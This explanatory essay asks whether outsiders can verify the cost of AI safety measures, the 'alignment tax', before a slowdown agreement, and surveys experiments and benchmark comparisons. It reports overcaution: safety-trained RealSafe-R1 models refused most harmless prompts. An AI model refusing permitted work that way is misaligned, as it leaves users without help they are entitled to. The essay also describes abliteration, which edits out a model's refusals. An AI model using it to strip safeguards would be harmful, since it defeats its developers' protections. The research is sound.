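# Can outsiders verify the cost of AI safety measures before a slowdown is agreed?

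## What is an alignment tax, and what would count as observing one?

An alignment tax is what a developer gives up by making an AI system safe, compared with building the same system without the safety measures. The loss can be lower performance, money and staff time, or delay. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its builders and users intend, and some researchers call the tax a safety tax. Contributors to the forum LessWrong warn in their entry on the term that "tax" can mislead, because much of the loss is developer time, extra computing or reduced performance rather than a direct expense.

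The size of this cost matters to anyone who wants AI companies to slow down together. A company has little excuse for skipping safety measures that cost little, and little need of a deal with its rivals before adopting them. But if the measures cost a lot, a careful company loses ground to a careless one, and joint restraint may be the only way either can adopt them without falling behind the other. The companies have the cost figures or could produce them, but outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies tell them. Outsiders here are anyone the developer neither employs nor controls, including rivals, governments, academic researchers and the public.

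### Where the idea came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, framed the cost of alignment as time in a 2017 article, *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth.) In a conference talk, *Current work in AI alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020) treated the tax as the cost of insisting on aligned systems and distinguished paying it from reducing it. Companies or governments pay the tax when they accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. Researchers reduce it when they advance the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align, or find ways to align the kinds that developers want to use anyway. A joint slowdown is a way of paying the tax, though the signatories could use the time they gain to reduce it.

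Researchers at the AI companies soon began to measure the alignment tax. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested Anthropic's language models with and without a long prompt that encouraged helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described the tax as "an additional cost for aligning the model" and added that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax.

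In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the cost of alignment into three kinds. A performance tax exists when the aligned model scores lower on some capability than the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, including researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built on GPT-3 and trained to follow instructions, Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that this tax came to 5 to 20 percent of the cost of developing GPT-3. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a raw model and having one aligned enough to release. That took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, and about three months once it could reuse the data and code.

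Leike also proposed measuring the performance tax in computing, which is closer to money. If the aligned model can regain the old score by using more computing on its answers, the tax is the percentage of extra computing. A model that always has to write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100 percent. Leike puts the tax at 40 percent for a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks. By his own definition it should be 30, since the model would have written one of the four answers anyway, unless it throws away a first attempt and then writes four more. His argument doesn't depend on the difference, but this accounting choice changes the figure by a third, and nobody would notice it in a headline number. This measure also covers only the computing a model uses while answering. Converting the performance loss into extra training computing gives a different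 quantity, a compute-equivalent tax, and the two may differ.

How high an alignment tax a developer can accept depends on what the system is for. Leike thought even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch suppliers, but that a much higher one could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research. If such research would cost 1 percent of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000 percent tax would raise that to 11 percent, which a company could plausibly accept.

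### A subtraction with one number missing

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the performance tax as a subtraction:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here θ_pre is the model before safety training, θ_safe is the same model afterwards, and Φ is the score on a fixed set of general tests. A positive result means the model lost ability. The comparison only makes sense at equal resources, because a developer could otherwise hide a loss by giving the safer model more computing power. The tax can also be measured by holding ability fixed and asking how much more the safe system costs to build. *The case for a negative alignment tax* uses this version, comparing a safe system with an "equally capable but unaligned counterfactual AI".

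The level of safety also has to be fixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measures the tax as the capability a model loses when its developer brings it to a stated safety target. Without a target, a developer who does hardly any safety work can truthfully report a tiny tax.

Outsiders have difficulty measuring an alignment tax because customers get the model with its safety measures already in place. The company has usually kept the version without them to itself, or never built it. To measure the cost of a particular safety measure, an outsider would ideally compare two versions of one model that differ only in that measure, but a company has no commercial reason to sell the version without it.

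It is also unclear which missing model to use as the baseline. The formula above uses the raw model, before safety training. Raw language models are awkward to use because they are trained to continue text, not to help the user. Leike reported that people on average clearly preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the raw GPT-3, with 175 billion. The tax on usefulness is therefore heavily negative against that baseline. But as Leike noted, the comparison leaves out content restrictions and other safety mitigations, which may carry a tax of their own. A comparison with a helpful-only model, which its developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, would expose that tax. The same finished product can have a negative tax against the raw model and a positive one against the helpful-only model, so a company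 could publish only the more flattering number without saying anything false.

The development tax has a worse version of the same problem. If OpenAI had not paid people to rate InstructGPT's answers, it would have spent the money on something else. The true comparison is with whatever that spending would have produced, which probably nobody knows, even inside the company.

Leike's own example shows how outsiders try to estimate an alignment tax by comparing competing products. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safety restrictions, which made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, came out with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike called this link between restrictions and adoption "only correlation", since the products differed in several other ways. Isolating the effect of the restrictions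 would require comparing DALL·E 2 with a version that lacked them, and Midjourney is a poor substitute for that version.

LessWrong's contributors call the two extremes of the alignment tax "No Tax" and "Max Tax". With No Tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so there is no reason to release the unaligned one. With Max Tax, aligning the system makes it useless, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no system. They expect the real tax to fall somewhere in between. Max Tax would be especially hard to observe from outside, because a company that tried to align a system and got nothing usable looks the same as one that never tried.

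The alignment tax can also be negative. Leike mentions cases in which alignment training raised a model's scores on several standard tests, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* extends this to a forecast that the expected penalty for building safe advanced AI looks less and less likely to materialise. A sceptical reply, *Here are some different things you might have clustered as "alignment tax"*, objects that the phrase covers several quantities. One is the average amount by which alignment work reduces the usefulness of AI. Another is how much harder it is to build the nearest safe version of a transformative AI (one powerful enough to remake society) than the nearest dangerous version. The first can be negative while the second is positive. This objection seems right, and it limits what any measurement on a current product can settle. A chatbot that became more useful through safety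 training is evidence about the average effect, but people who want a slowdown are mostly worried about the difference in difficulty, which concerns systems that do not exist yet. Leike similarly says of the time tax that a faster alignment pipeline for today's models will not shorten the work on later ones if the techniques stop working at some point.

### Claims, disclosures and results that others can check

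Evidence about the tax comes in three grades, and arguments about it often slide from one to another.

The weakest evidence is a company's own claim. Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. That may well be true, but the sentence gives no amount or baseline. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term loss to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice, for reasons that are hard to see. The last point matters most here, because a sacrifice that a company had to make anyway is not an alignment tax.

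According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has said that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it is delaying the pretraining of its own next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. These are precise claims about an alignment tax measured in time, but they are still only claims. To check the six-week figure, an outsider would have to know when pretraining would otherwise have begun, and whether the chips and data would have been ready.

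Data that the company discloses is better. Askell and colleagues published scores for models of many sizes with and without their prompt, which consisted of 4,600 words of invented conversations. The prompt tended to lower the scores of small models and left those of large models about the same. Since a prompt doesn't change the model itself, this is an unusually clean matched pair. The researchers also released the prompt and their alignment tests, so outsiders can look for mistakes and repeat the experiment on another model. But only Anthropic could repeat it on Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic had chosen which tests to report.

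The strongest grade is a result that an outsider can reproduce or check without the developer's help. Outsiders can already do this with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared aligned and unaligned versions of four such models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and recorded how often each version refused requests and how it scored on general tests across ten languages. Anyone with the same pairs of models and enough computing power can repeat the comparison. However, an unaligned version of a finished model is not quite the model its developer would have built if safety had never been a goal.

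Outsiders can sometimes raise evidence from one grade to the next. Canale took public data on training small open models to resist attacks, fixed his analysis plan in advance, and worked out how the computing needed to reach a set level of resistance grows with model size. He needed no company's permission. He also distinguishes observed alignment, which the evaluation in use shows, from audited alignment, which a further audit reveals, and from true alignment, which nobody observes directly because an audit can miss failures too. Similarly, reproducing a measurement of the tax confirms the number but leaves open whether the tests captured everything the model lost.

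Here, a figure is "credible" if a party whose interests run against the claimant's would accept it. When the leaders of the largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote in a post, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies writing them (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). A reader like Sacks will not take a company's account of its own sacrifices on trust, but he might accept a test that his own experts had run.

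Opponents usually believe what they can check, but credibility does not follow the three grades exactly. They may believe a bare admission if it hurts the person making it, and they may doubt even a large set of disclosed data if the discloser chose what to include.

### Why the time before an agreement is different

A slowdown agreement is a joint commitment by companies or states to limit the pace of AI development, whether through a mild speed limit or a full pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses "pacing" for the milder end, where training continues but companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. He calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) also prefers pacing to a pause but complains that "no one knows what that means."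 A six-week delay and a two-year pause would impose very different alignment taxes, so the tax that outsiders would need to verify depends on which agreement is under discussion.

An agreement can oblige its signatories to report what safety costs them and to admit inspectors who check, but until one exists, an outsider who wants the figure has to ask for it. The risk assessments that Amodei wants the law to require would not provide it by themselves, since a company can describe a danger fully without stating what it cost to protect against it. The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 does not give inspectors a right of entry either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super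 Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules, so auditors come by invitation and see only what the company agrees to show them.

The evidence that would best establish the tax, such as a helpful-only model or a detailed record of how a company used its computing power, is also useful to competitors. A company that proves its tax is high also shows customers that a less careful supplier may offer more. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The same pressure discourages a company from disclosing its tax alone. Companies could disclose more safely if they all did so at once, but that would itself require an agreement.

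As of December 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) have endorsed slower development, but they have not settled how slow it should be, and no binding slowdown agreement exists. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company.

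## How large is the tax in published experiments?

Published estimates of the performance tax range from a loss of about two-thirds of a model's reasoning score to a slight gain. Most of that spread comes from how the researchers did the safety training and what they compared the result with. Nearly all the estimates come from small or medium-sized open-weight models, because those are the ones outsiders can retrain.

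### The first measurements

For its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers the model towards answers that people would rate highly. The resulting model scored below GPT-3 on several public tests, including two of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), one of picking the sensible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and one of French-to-English translation.

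OpenAI then mixed pretraining text back into the training, so each update pushed the model both towards better-rated answers and towards predicting that text. This shrank the losses on all of these tests without making people like the answers less, and it worked better than a heavier penalty for departing from the starting model. The new model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still scored lower on reading comprehension and translation.

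Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, credit Lin and colleagues (2024) with the first comprehensive study of the tax. Working with OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, Lin's team found that RLHF cost it ability in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. The best remedy they tried was a simple one, which was to average the model's parameters from before and after RLHF:

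$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + a\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Lowering *a* from 1 towards 0 restores earlier abilities but reduces alignment. The measured tax was therefore a curve, and a company could truthfully quote any point on it. Wang and colleagues add that such remedies still leave a small loss.

### Reasoning models

The largest losses occur in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. They did this once with each of two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they built, gives every question a short stock thought and a flat refusal. SafeChain, from another group, includes long reasoning about each request. They tested ability on AIME24 (30 problems from an American mathematics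 competition), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems).

Before safety training, the model averaged 63.4 percent on these tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4 percent of a separate set of 1,000 harmful questions. DirectRefusal cut the harmful answers to 0.8 percent and the average score to 32.5 percent. SafeChain cut the harmful answers to 30.8 percent and the average score to 56.3 percent. The ordinary Qwen model from which other researchers had made s1.1-32B averages 40.8 percent, so about ten minutes of DirectRefusal training erased the entire gain from learning to reason and left the score 8.3 points below the ordinary model's.

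Results differed for two other models. On GPQA, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost 15 points after training on DirectRefusal but only one after training on SafeChain. The other model, LIMO, lost eight points after training on SafeChain, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. Because LIMO became no safer, its loss looks more like damage from careless training than a tax.

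Huang and colleagues concluded that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when safety training follows reasoning training. But SafeChain's text came from a close relative of the DeepSeek model, and they guessed that safety examples might do less harm when they resemble what a model would have written anyway.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this guess on s1.1-7B, a smaller model in the same series. Their method, DGR, has the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. If a rewrite runs on without ending or turns into commentary on the task, DGR uses the original example instead.

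Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had already tried something similar in *RealSafe-R1*. They had the large model DeepSeek-R1 write 15,000 reasoned refusals, then used these to train five smaller models that DeepSeek had previously trained on R1's output.

| Study | Model | Safety data | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63.4 | 32.5 |
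| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, original | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, rewritten | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | STAR-1, original | 57.8 | 40.7 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | STAR-1, rewritten | 57.8 | 44.1 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | R1-ACT, original | 57.8 | 21.1 |
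| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | R1-ACT, rewritten | 57.8 | 42.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | R1's own refusals | 55.7 | 56.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | R1's own refusals | 69.7 | 70.3 |

The three teams averaged over different tests, so the rows compare only within a study.

Rewriting the DirectRefusal data shrank the loss from 39 points to 9, and Xie and colleagues also found that models lost more reasoning ability the further training had moved them from their original behaviour. But a mismatch in wording can't explain all of the loss, because rewriting STAR-1, another public safety dataset, recovered only 3 of the 17 lost points. Rewriting the DirectRefusal data also lowered the share of safe responses, from 99.5 to 96.3 percent on average and from 98.8 to 91.2 percent on a test built from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to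 get around a model's refusals.

Some of the lost points may not reflect lost ability. Xie and colleagues cut off each response, including the reasoning, at 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7 on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, half the score of the ordinary Qwen model of the same size, perhaps because it failed to finish its answers or put them in the expected form.

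The RealSafe-R1 averages understate the tax on reasoning because one of the five tests they include is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The safety-trained models improved on it at all five model sizes, which is a real benefit but not a gain in reasoning. With TruthfulQA included, the change in the average ranges from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 2.4, so the tax appears to be about zero. Without it, the average falls at four of the five sizes, by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell at all five sizes, though at 32 billion parameters the fall amounts to one problem out of 166.

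The paper reports a much larger cost in a table of safety results. XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The original 32-billion-parameter model complied fully with 94 percent of them, and the safety-trained version with 79 percent. At 7 billion parameters, full compliance fell from 90 percent to 9.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues call this "a slight increase in refusals", which badly understates the result for the smaller model, which now refuses nearly nine in ten of these prompts. The likely cause is that all 15,000 training examples were refusals, so the models saw no examples of when to comply. The method preserved the models' mathematical ability but made them less willing to answer harmless requests, a cost that the average score doesn't reflect.

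### Adding ability to a model that is already safe

Huang's team did the safety training last. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, published by Amazon, Cho, Song and colleagues instead compared existing models with versions given further training in mathematics or programming, to measure how much safety was lost. This loss is distinct from the alignment tax but relevant to it. A developer who can add ability to a safe model without making it less safe can avoid a final round of safety training that damages its abilities.

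The study compared two ways of making a model more capable. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy worked examples. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts problems and earns a reward when a program confirms the answer is right. Across five sets of harmful prompts, supervised fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowered it by about 3.

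Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. This kind of reinforcement learning makes a model favour whichever of its existing lines of reasoning succeed. If success on the task is statistically independent of safety, the mix of safe and unsafe reasoning stays the same.

The comparison makes the second method look better than it should, though, because that method added much less ability, and training that hardly changes a model will hardly change its safety. Training with verifiable rewards raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 81.6 to 82.2 on MATH500 and from 13.3 to 16.7 on AIME24, where the gain amounts to one more problem solved. Supervised fine-tuning raised the same starting model's scores to 91.6 and 53.3 (the result is s1.1-32B, the model that Huang's team later damaged).

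Some of the smaller models learned much more from verifiable rewards. One version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 17 points on MATH500 and became safer on four of the five prompt sets. But that model had little safety to lose, since it gave harmful answers to 63 percent of the largest set before the extra training. On that same set, the rate of harmful answers rose by 0.6 to 5.8 points in all four reward-trained models not built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These results suggest that training with verifiable rewards harms safety much less than training on worked examples, but they don't support the paper's conclusion that it avoids the trade-off altogether.

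### Alignment from the start of training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to build in good behaviour from the start of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary text and another on the same text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. The model trained only on ordinary text is an unusually good baseline because the researchers built it themselves and didn't have to reconstruct it from a finished product.

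On questions offering one aligned and one misaligned action, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, and the model that saw the extra documents throughout chose it 9 percent of the time. After both had gone through the same later training, the ordinary model averaged 49 percent on seven ability tests and the other model averaged 45 percent. Two versions that saw such documents only near the end averaged 47 percent.

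The paper describes this as a minimal safety tax. A loss of 4 points from a baseline of 49 is about 8 percent, not far below the 10 percent that Leike thought might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch, although benchmark points and customers' money are different units. The losses were uneven. The version trained on the documents throughout fell from 85 to 74 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, but its ability to follow instructions did not change. The two late versions did slightly better than the baseline at school mathematics but lost six points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

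Each training run took about 20,000 hours of high-end AI chip time, so the team trained each version only once. Nobody knows how much two ordinary models would have differed by chance, and chance could explain part of a gap of 2 to 4 points.

### The cost in different languages

A model may answer poorly in Thai because of its safety training or because it was already weak in Thai. To separate these causes, *Who Pays More for Safety?* first compares aligned and unaligned versions of the same model in the same language, then compares languages.

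The researchers made the unaligned versions using "abliteration", which finds the direction in a model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and edits the model's parameters to remove it. This stops most refusals without any new training. The test prompts were harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). GPT-5-mini compared the two versions' answers, and the "safety cost" is the percentage of comparisons that the unaligned version won. In a check against three native speakers, GPT-5-mini picked the same winner as the human in roughly nine out of ten cases where both picked one.

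| Model family | Safety cost in English | Average of five other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 17.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 28.4 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.1 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3, reasoning switched off | 57.4 | 47.1 |

The tax is higher for people who don't use English with Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, almost the same with Llama 3.3, and lower with Qwen3, so the results don't support the paper's headline claim that it is consistently higher. Where the gap exists, it seems to be real, since it shrinks by only about 30 percent when the comparison is limited to answers of similar length. On everyday prompts that wouldn't trigger a refusal, the gap falls to 6 points for Gemma 3 and to zero for Qwen2.5, so most of the extra tax comes from requests close to the line between allowed and forbidden.

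The researchers found that alignment cut Qwen3's unsafe answers by 72 percentage points in English and by 65 to 72 in the other languages. This gives little support to their explanation that Qwen3's tax is low outside English because safety training doesn't take effect there.

For the size of the tax, the level matters more than the gap. A safety cost of 50 means that neither version was better. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 score well below 50 in every language, so their aligned versions usually gave the *more* helpful answer, even on prompts chosen to provoke needless refusals. Taken at face value, that is a negative tax. It may instead mean that abliteration damaged the models. On ordinary ability tests in English, the aligned versions scored 0.6 to 2.5 points higher than the abliterated ones. (The caption to these figures treats them as losses due to alignment, but the subtraction runs the other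 way.)

The researchers checked their method by training two versions of the raw model Qwen3-8B-Base. Both trained on the same 60,000 instruction-following examples. One then got 20,000 more examples of the same kind, and the other got 20,000 English safety examples. In English, the version without safety data won 57.9 percent of comparisons, which is a modest positive tax. In the four other languages, it won only 40 to 44 percent. The two versions also differed in how much non-English training data they had, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of safety training. Still, the version without safety data is close to a true helpful-only model, and such baselines are rare in public research.

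### A geometric account

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, asks what kind of mathematical object these experiments are measuring. The theory treats a model's internal state as a point in a space with many dimensions. It assumes that moving in one direction makes the model safer and that moving in another makes it better at some task. Alignment training can move the point by a distance of at most *B*, which stands for how much the developer lets training change the model. The largest possible safety gain is then

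$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$$

where Δ_C is the change in ability and α is the angle between the two directions. At a right angle the developer can spend the whole budget *B* on safety and lose no ability. At other angles, a developer who insists on keeping ability exactly where it was can gain only *B* sin α.

Young defines a tax rate, τ, which for a single ability equals cos²α. A rate of 0 means that improving safety doesn't reduce ability. A rate of 1 can mean either that safety and ability rise together (α is zero, and the formula reduces to Δ_S = Δ_C) or that one rises only as the other falls (α is 180 degrees). Young describes only the second case, saying that at a rate of 1 "any safety gain requires capability loss". The rate can't distinguish the two because squaring the cosine removes its sign. For the same reason, the rate is 0.25 at both 60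 and 120 degrees, although a developer who uses the whole budget *B* on safety gains *B*/2 of ability at 60 degrees and loses *B*/2 at 120. The rate therefore measures how strongly safety and ability are linked, and the sign of the cosine is needed to tell whether ability rises or falls as safety improves.

The theory's most useful prediction is that part of the overlap between safety and ability should shrink roughly in proportion as a model gets wider. This part arises only because a small model has to pack many unrelated features into too few dimensions. The rest comes from the tasks themselves and should persist at any size. Young's suggested examples are persuasive writing, which draws on the same skills as manipulation, and chemistry, where legitimate work requires the same knowledge as dangerous synthesis. Someone with access to a family of models could plot the tax for each task against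 model size and see which curves flatten out above zero.

Young did not run that test or any other experiment. Young fits the theory to earlier results, including Lin's averaging and the reasoning losses in *Safety Tax*, but acknowledges that these fits are not evidence because many theories would fit equally well. The theory covers only small changes to a model, averaged over typical inputs. Training that cuts a MATH500 score from 81 to 10, as DirectRefusal did to s1.1-7B, probably changes the model far too much for the theory to apply.

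### Is the tax zero, or even negative?

These experiments give some support to the optimistic forecast in *The case for a negative alignment tax*. On this view, a measured tax is mostly a sign of poor safety training. The worst losses came from crude methods, and better data removed most of them. Safety training also improved some things that customers want, such as truthfulness in all five RealSafe-R1 models. The geometry allows for gains as well, since safety and ability don't have to conflict.

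I think that is about half right, or rather, the experiments bear out its first half: much of the published tax is avoidable.

The evidence that careful work brings the tax to zero is weaker. RealSafe-R1's average score held steady, but it refused many more harmless requests. Scores still fell by 9 to 16 points with DGR and by 2 to 4 points with alignment pretraining. The strongest evidence for a negative tax is the win rates of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 against versions edited to remove their alignment, but the editing may have damaged those versions. When researchers trained a nearly helpful-only model for comparison, the tax in English was positive.

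None of this rules out a zero tax. A developer with more money and patience than these teams could probably shrink the remaining losses. But a claim of zero has to cover every ability the model might have lost, and each of these studies tested only a few.

### Why the estimates differ, and what they say about frontier models

The training method makes the biggest difference, but the studies rarely change one part of it at a time. RealSafe-R1 used refusals in a familiar style, but it also made one pass through the data, where Huang's team made five, and used a tenth of their learning rate (the size of each training step). Its better scores may come as much from gentler training as from better examples. Xie and colleagues report that as few as ten examples produced effective refusals, so the usual thousand may be far more than a model needs.

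The tax also seems to be larger for smaller models. The same DirectRefusal data lowered MATH500 scores by 71 points for s1.1-7B and 43 for s1.1-32B. RealSafe-R1's needless refusals were far worse in its two smallest models than in its largest, and Askell's team found in 2021 that a long alignment prompt hurt small models more than large ones. On GPQA, s1.1-7B lost 14 points and s1.1-32B lost 23, but the smaller model ended at 25.8 percent, about what guessing would earn on four-option questions, so it could hardly have lost more.

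These results are not a reliable guide to the tax on a frontier model. The largest model in the recent experiments has 72 billion parameters, and Tice and colleagues describe their own models as orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial ones. Frontier developers also don't train a finished reasoning model on a thousand refusals, as Huang and colleagues did. Huang and colleagues call their procedure a simplified version of the real one, and quote DeepSeek's account of a final stage that works on harmlessness while "simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". The 31-point loss is best read as a warning about one crude method, and a frontier company would probably notice and fix such a loss before release.

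The real tax could still be larger than the mildest results suggest. These experiments mostly measure the tax from training a model to refuse, or to choose the better of two actions. They leave out the classifiers, monitoring and access limits used in commercial systems. They also test short questions with short answers. None had a model work for hours on a software or research project, the kind of work that companies now sell and that a slowdown would be meant to restrain.

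## Can benchmark comparisons isolate the tax from outside?

Outsiders can only partly isolate the tax by comparing benchmark scores. Anthropic has published scores for one frontier model with its safeguards on and off, which give some indication of how much performance users lose to the filters around a finished model. Outsiders still mostly can't see how much performance such a model loses through safety training, and many of the published gaps are smaller than the tests can reliably detect. How much outsiders can learn from a gap depends on what else differs between the two models.

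### Rival products and successive versions

Anyone can compare two companies' released models, but the comparison reveals almost nothing about the tax. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that block much work in cybersecurity and biology. It scored 80 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software repairs, against 58.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on how it tested the model. The 21-point lead can't be attributed to the safeguards because too much else differs between the products, as with DALL·E 2 and its competitors.

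The testing set-up also affects the scores. A model does software tasks through a harness, a program that runs its commands and returns the results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks done by typing commands to a computer, GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent when the benchmark's maintainer ran it and 83 percent when Anthropic ran the same configuration. The set-up matters more in a case reported by Vellum, a software vendor. On another benchmark, a public leaderboard put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.0 percent and Fable 5 at 21.4, while Anthropic's own set-up gave 29.0 and 24.7. Anthropic considers the two sets of results the same within noise. But a tax is measured as a gap between scores, and the gap between these two models was 8.6 points on the leaderboard and only 4.3 in Anthropic's set-up.

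Successive versions of one company's model have more in common, but developers usually change ability and safety together. Fable 5 scored 42.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later edition with different tasks, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent in September. Anthropic had both trained a new model and loosened the safeguards. The software blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Anthropic counted 60 percent fewer false alarms from the cybersecurity filters. The gain of nearly 14 points combines the effects of both changes. A score for the old model without its safeguards would help separate them, but Anthropic's launch table doesn't include one.

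A developer can also change the filters while keeping the model's name. For this reason, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, calls any score that includes the filters a moving target.

### Open-weight models before and after safety training

With an open-weight model, an outsider can add safety training, as Huang and colleagues did, or remove its effects, and then test both versions the same way. Any clear fall in the scores is due to that change. But this doesn't show how much the original developer's safety work lowered the model's scores, because the developer used different data at a different stage of training.

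Retraining the model from scratch without safety data would not solve this. As *Who Pays More for Safety?* points out, companies keep their safety-training data private, so an outsider's retrained version would differ from the released model in more than its safety training. Abliteration avoids that problem, but it requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

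Anyone can count a closed model's refusals, but the study also suggests that refusal counts alone miss part of the safety tax. On two of its three sets of harmless but alarming prompts, refusal rates varied between languages much less than the measured tax did. The rest of the tax came from prompts that both versions answered, where the most common reasons for preferring one answer were that it was more usable or more complete.

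### One closed model with safeguards on and off

Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to a small number of trusted partners, has the same parameters as Fable 5 but with the relevant safeguards lifted. In Fable 5, automatic filters called classifiers flag requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic published scores for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on four benchmarks in June, and for their 5.1 successors on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in September.

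| Benchmark | Version | Safeguards lifted (Mythos) | Safeguards on (Fable) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 5 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 5 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 0.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 5.1 |

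This is unusually good evidence about a frontier model, and it covers the classifiers that the academic experiments leave out, but the gaps still need careful interpretation.

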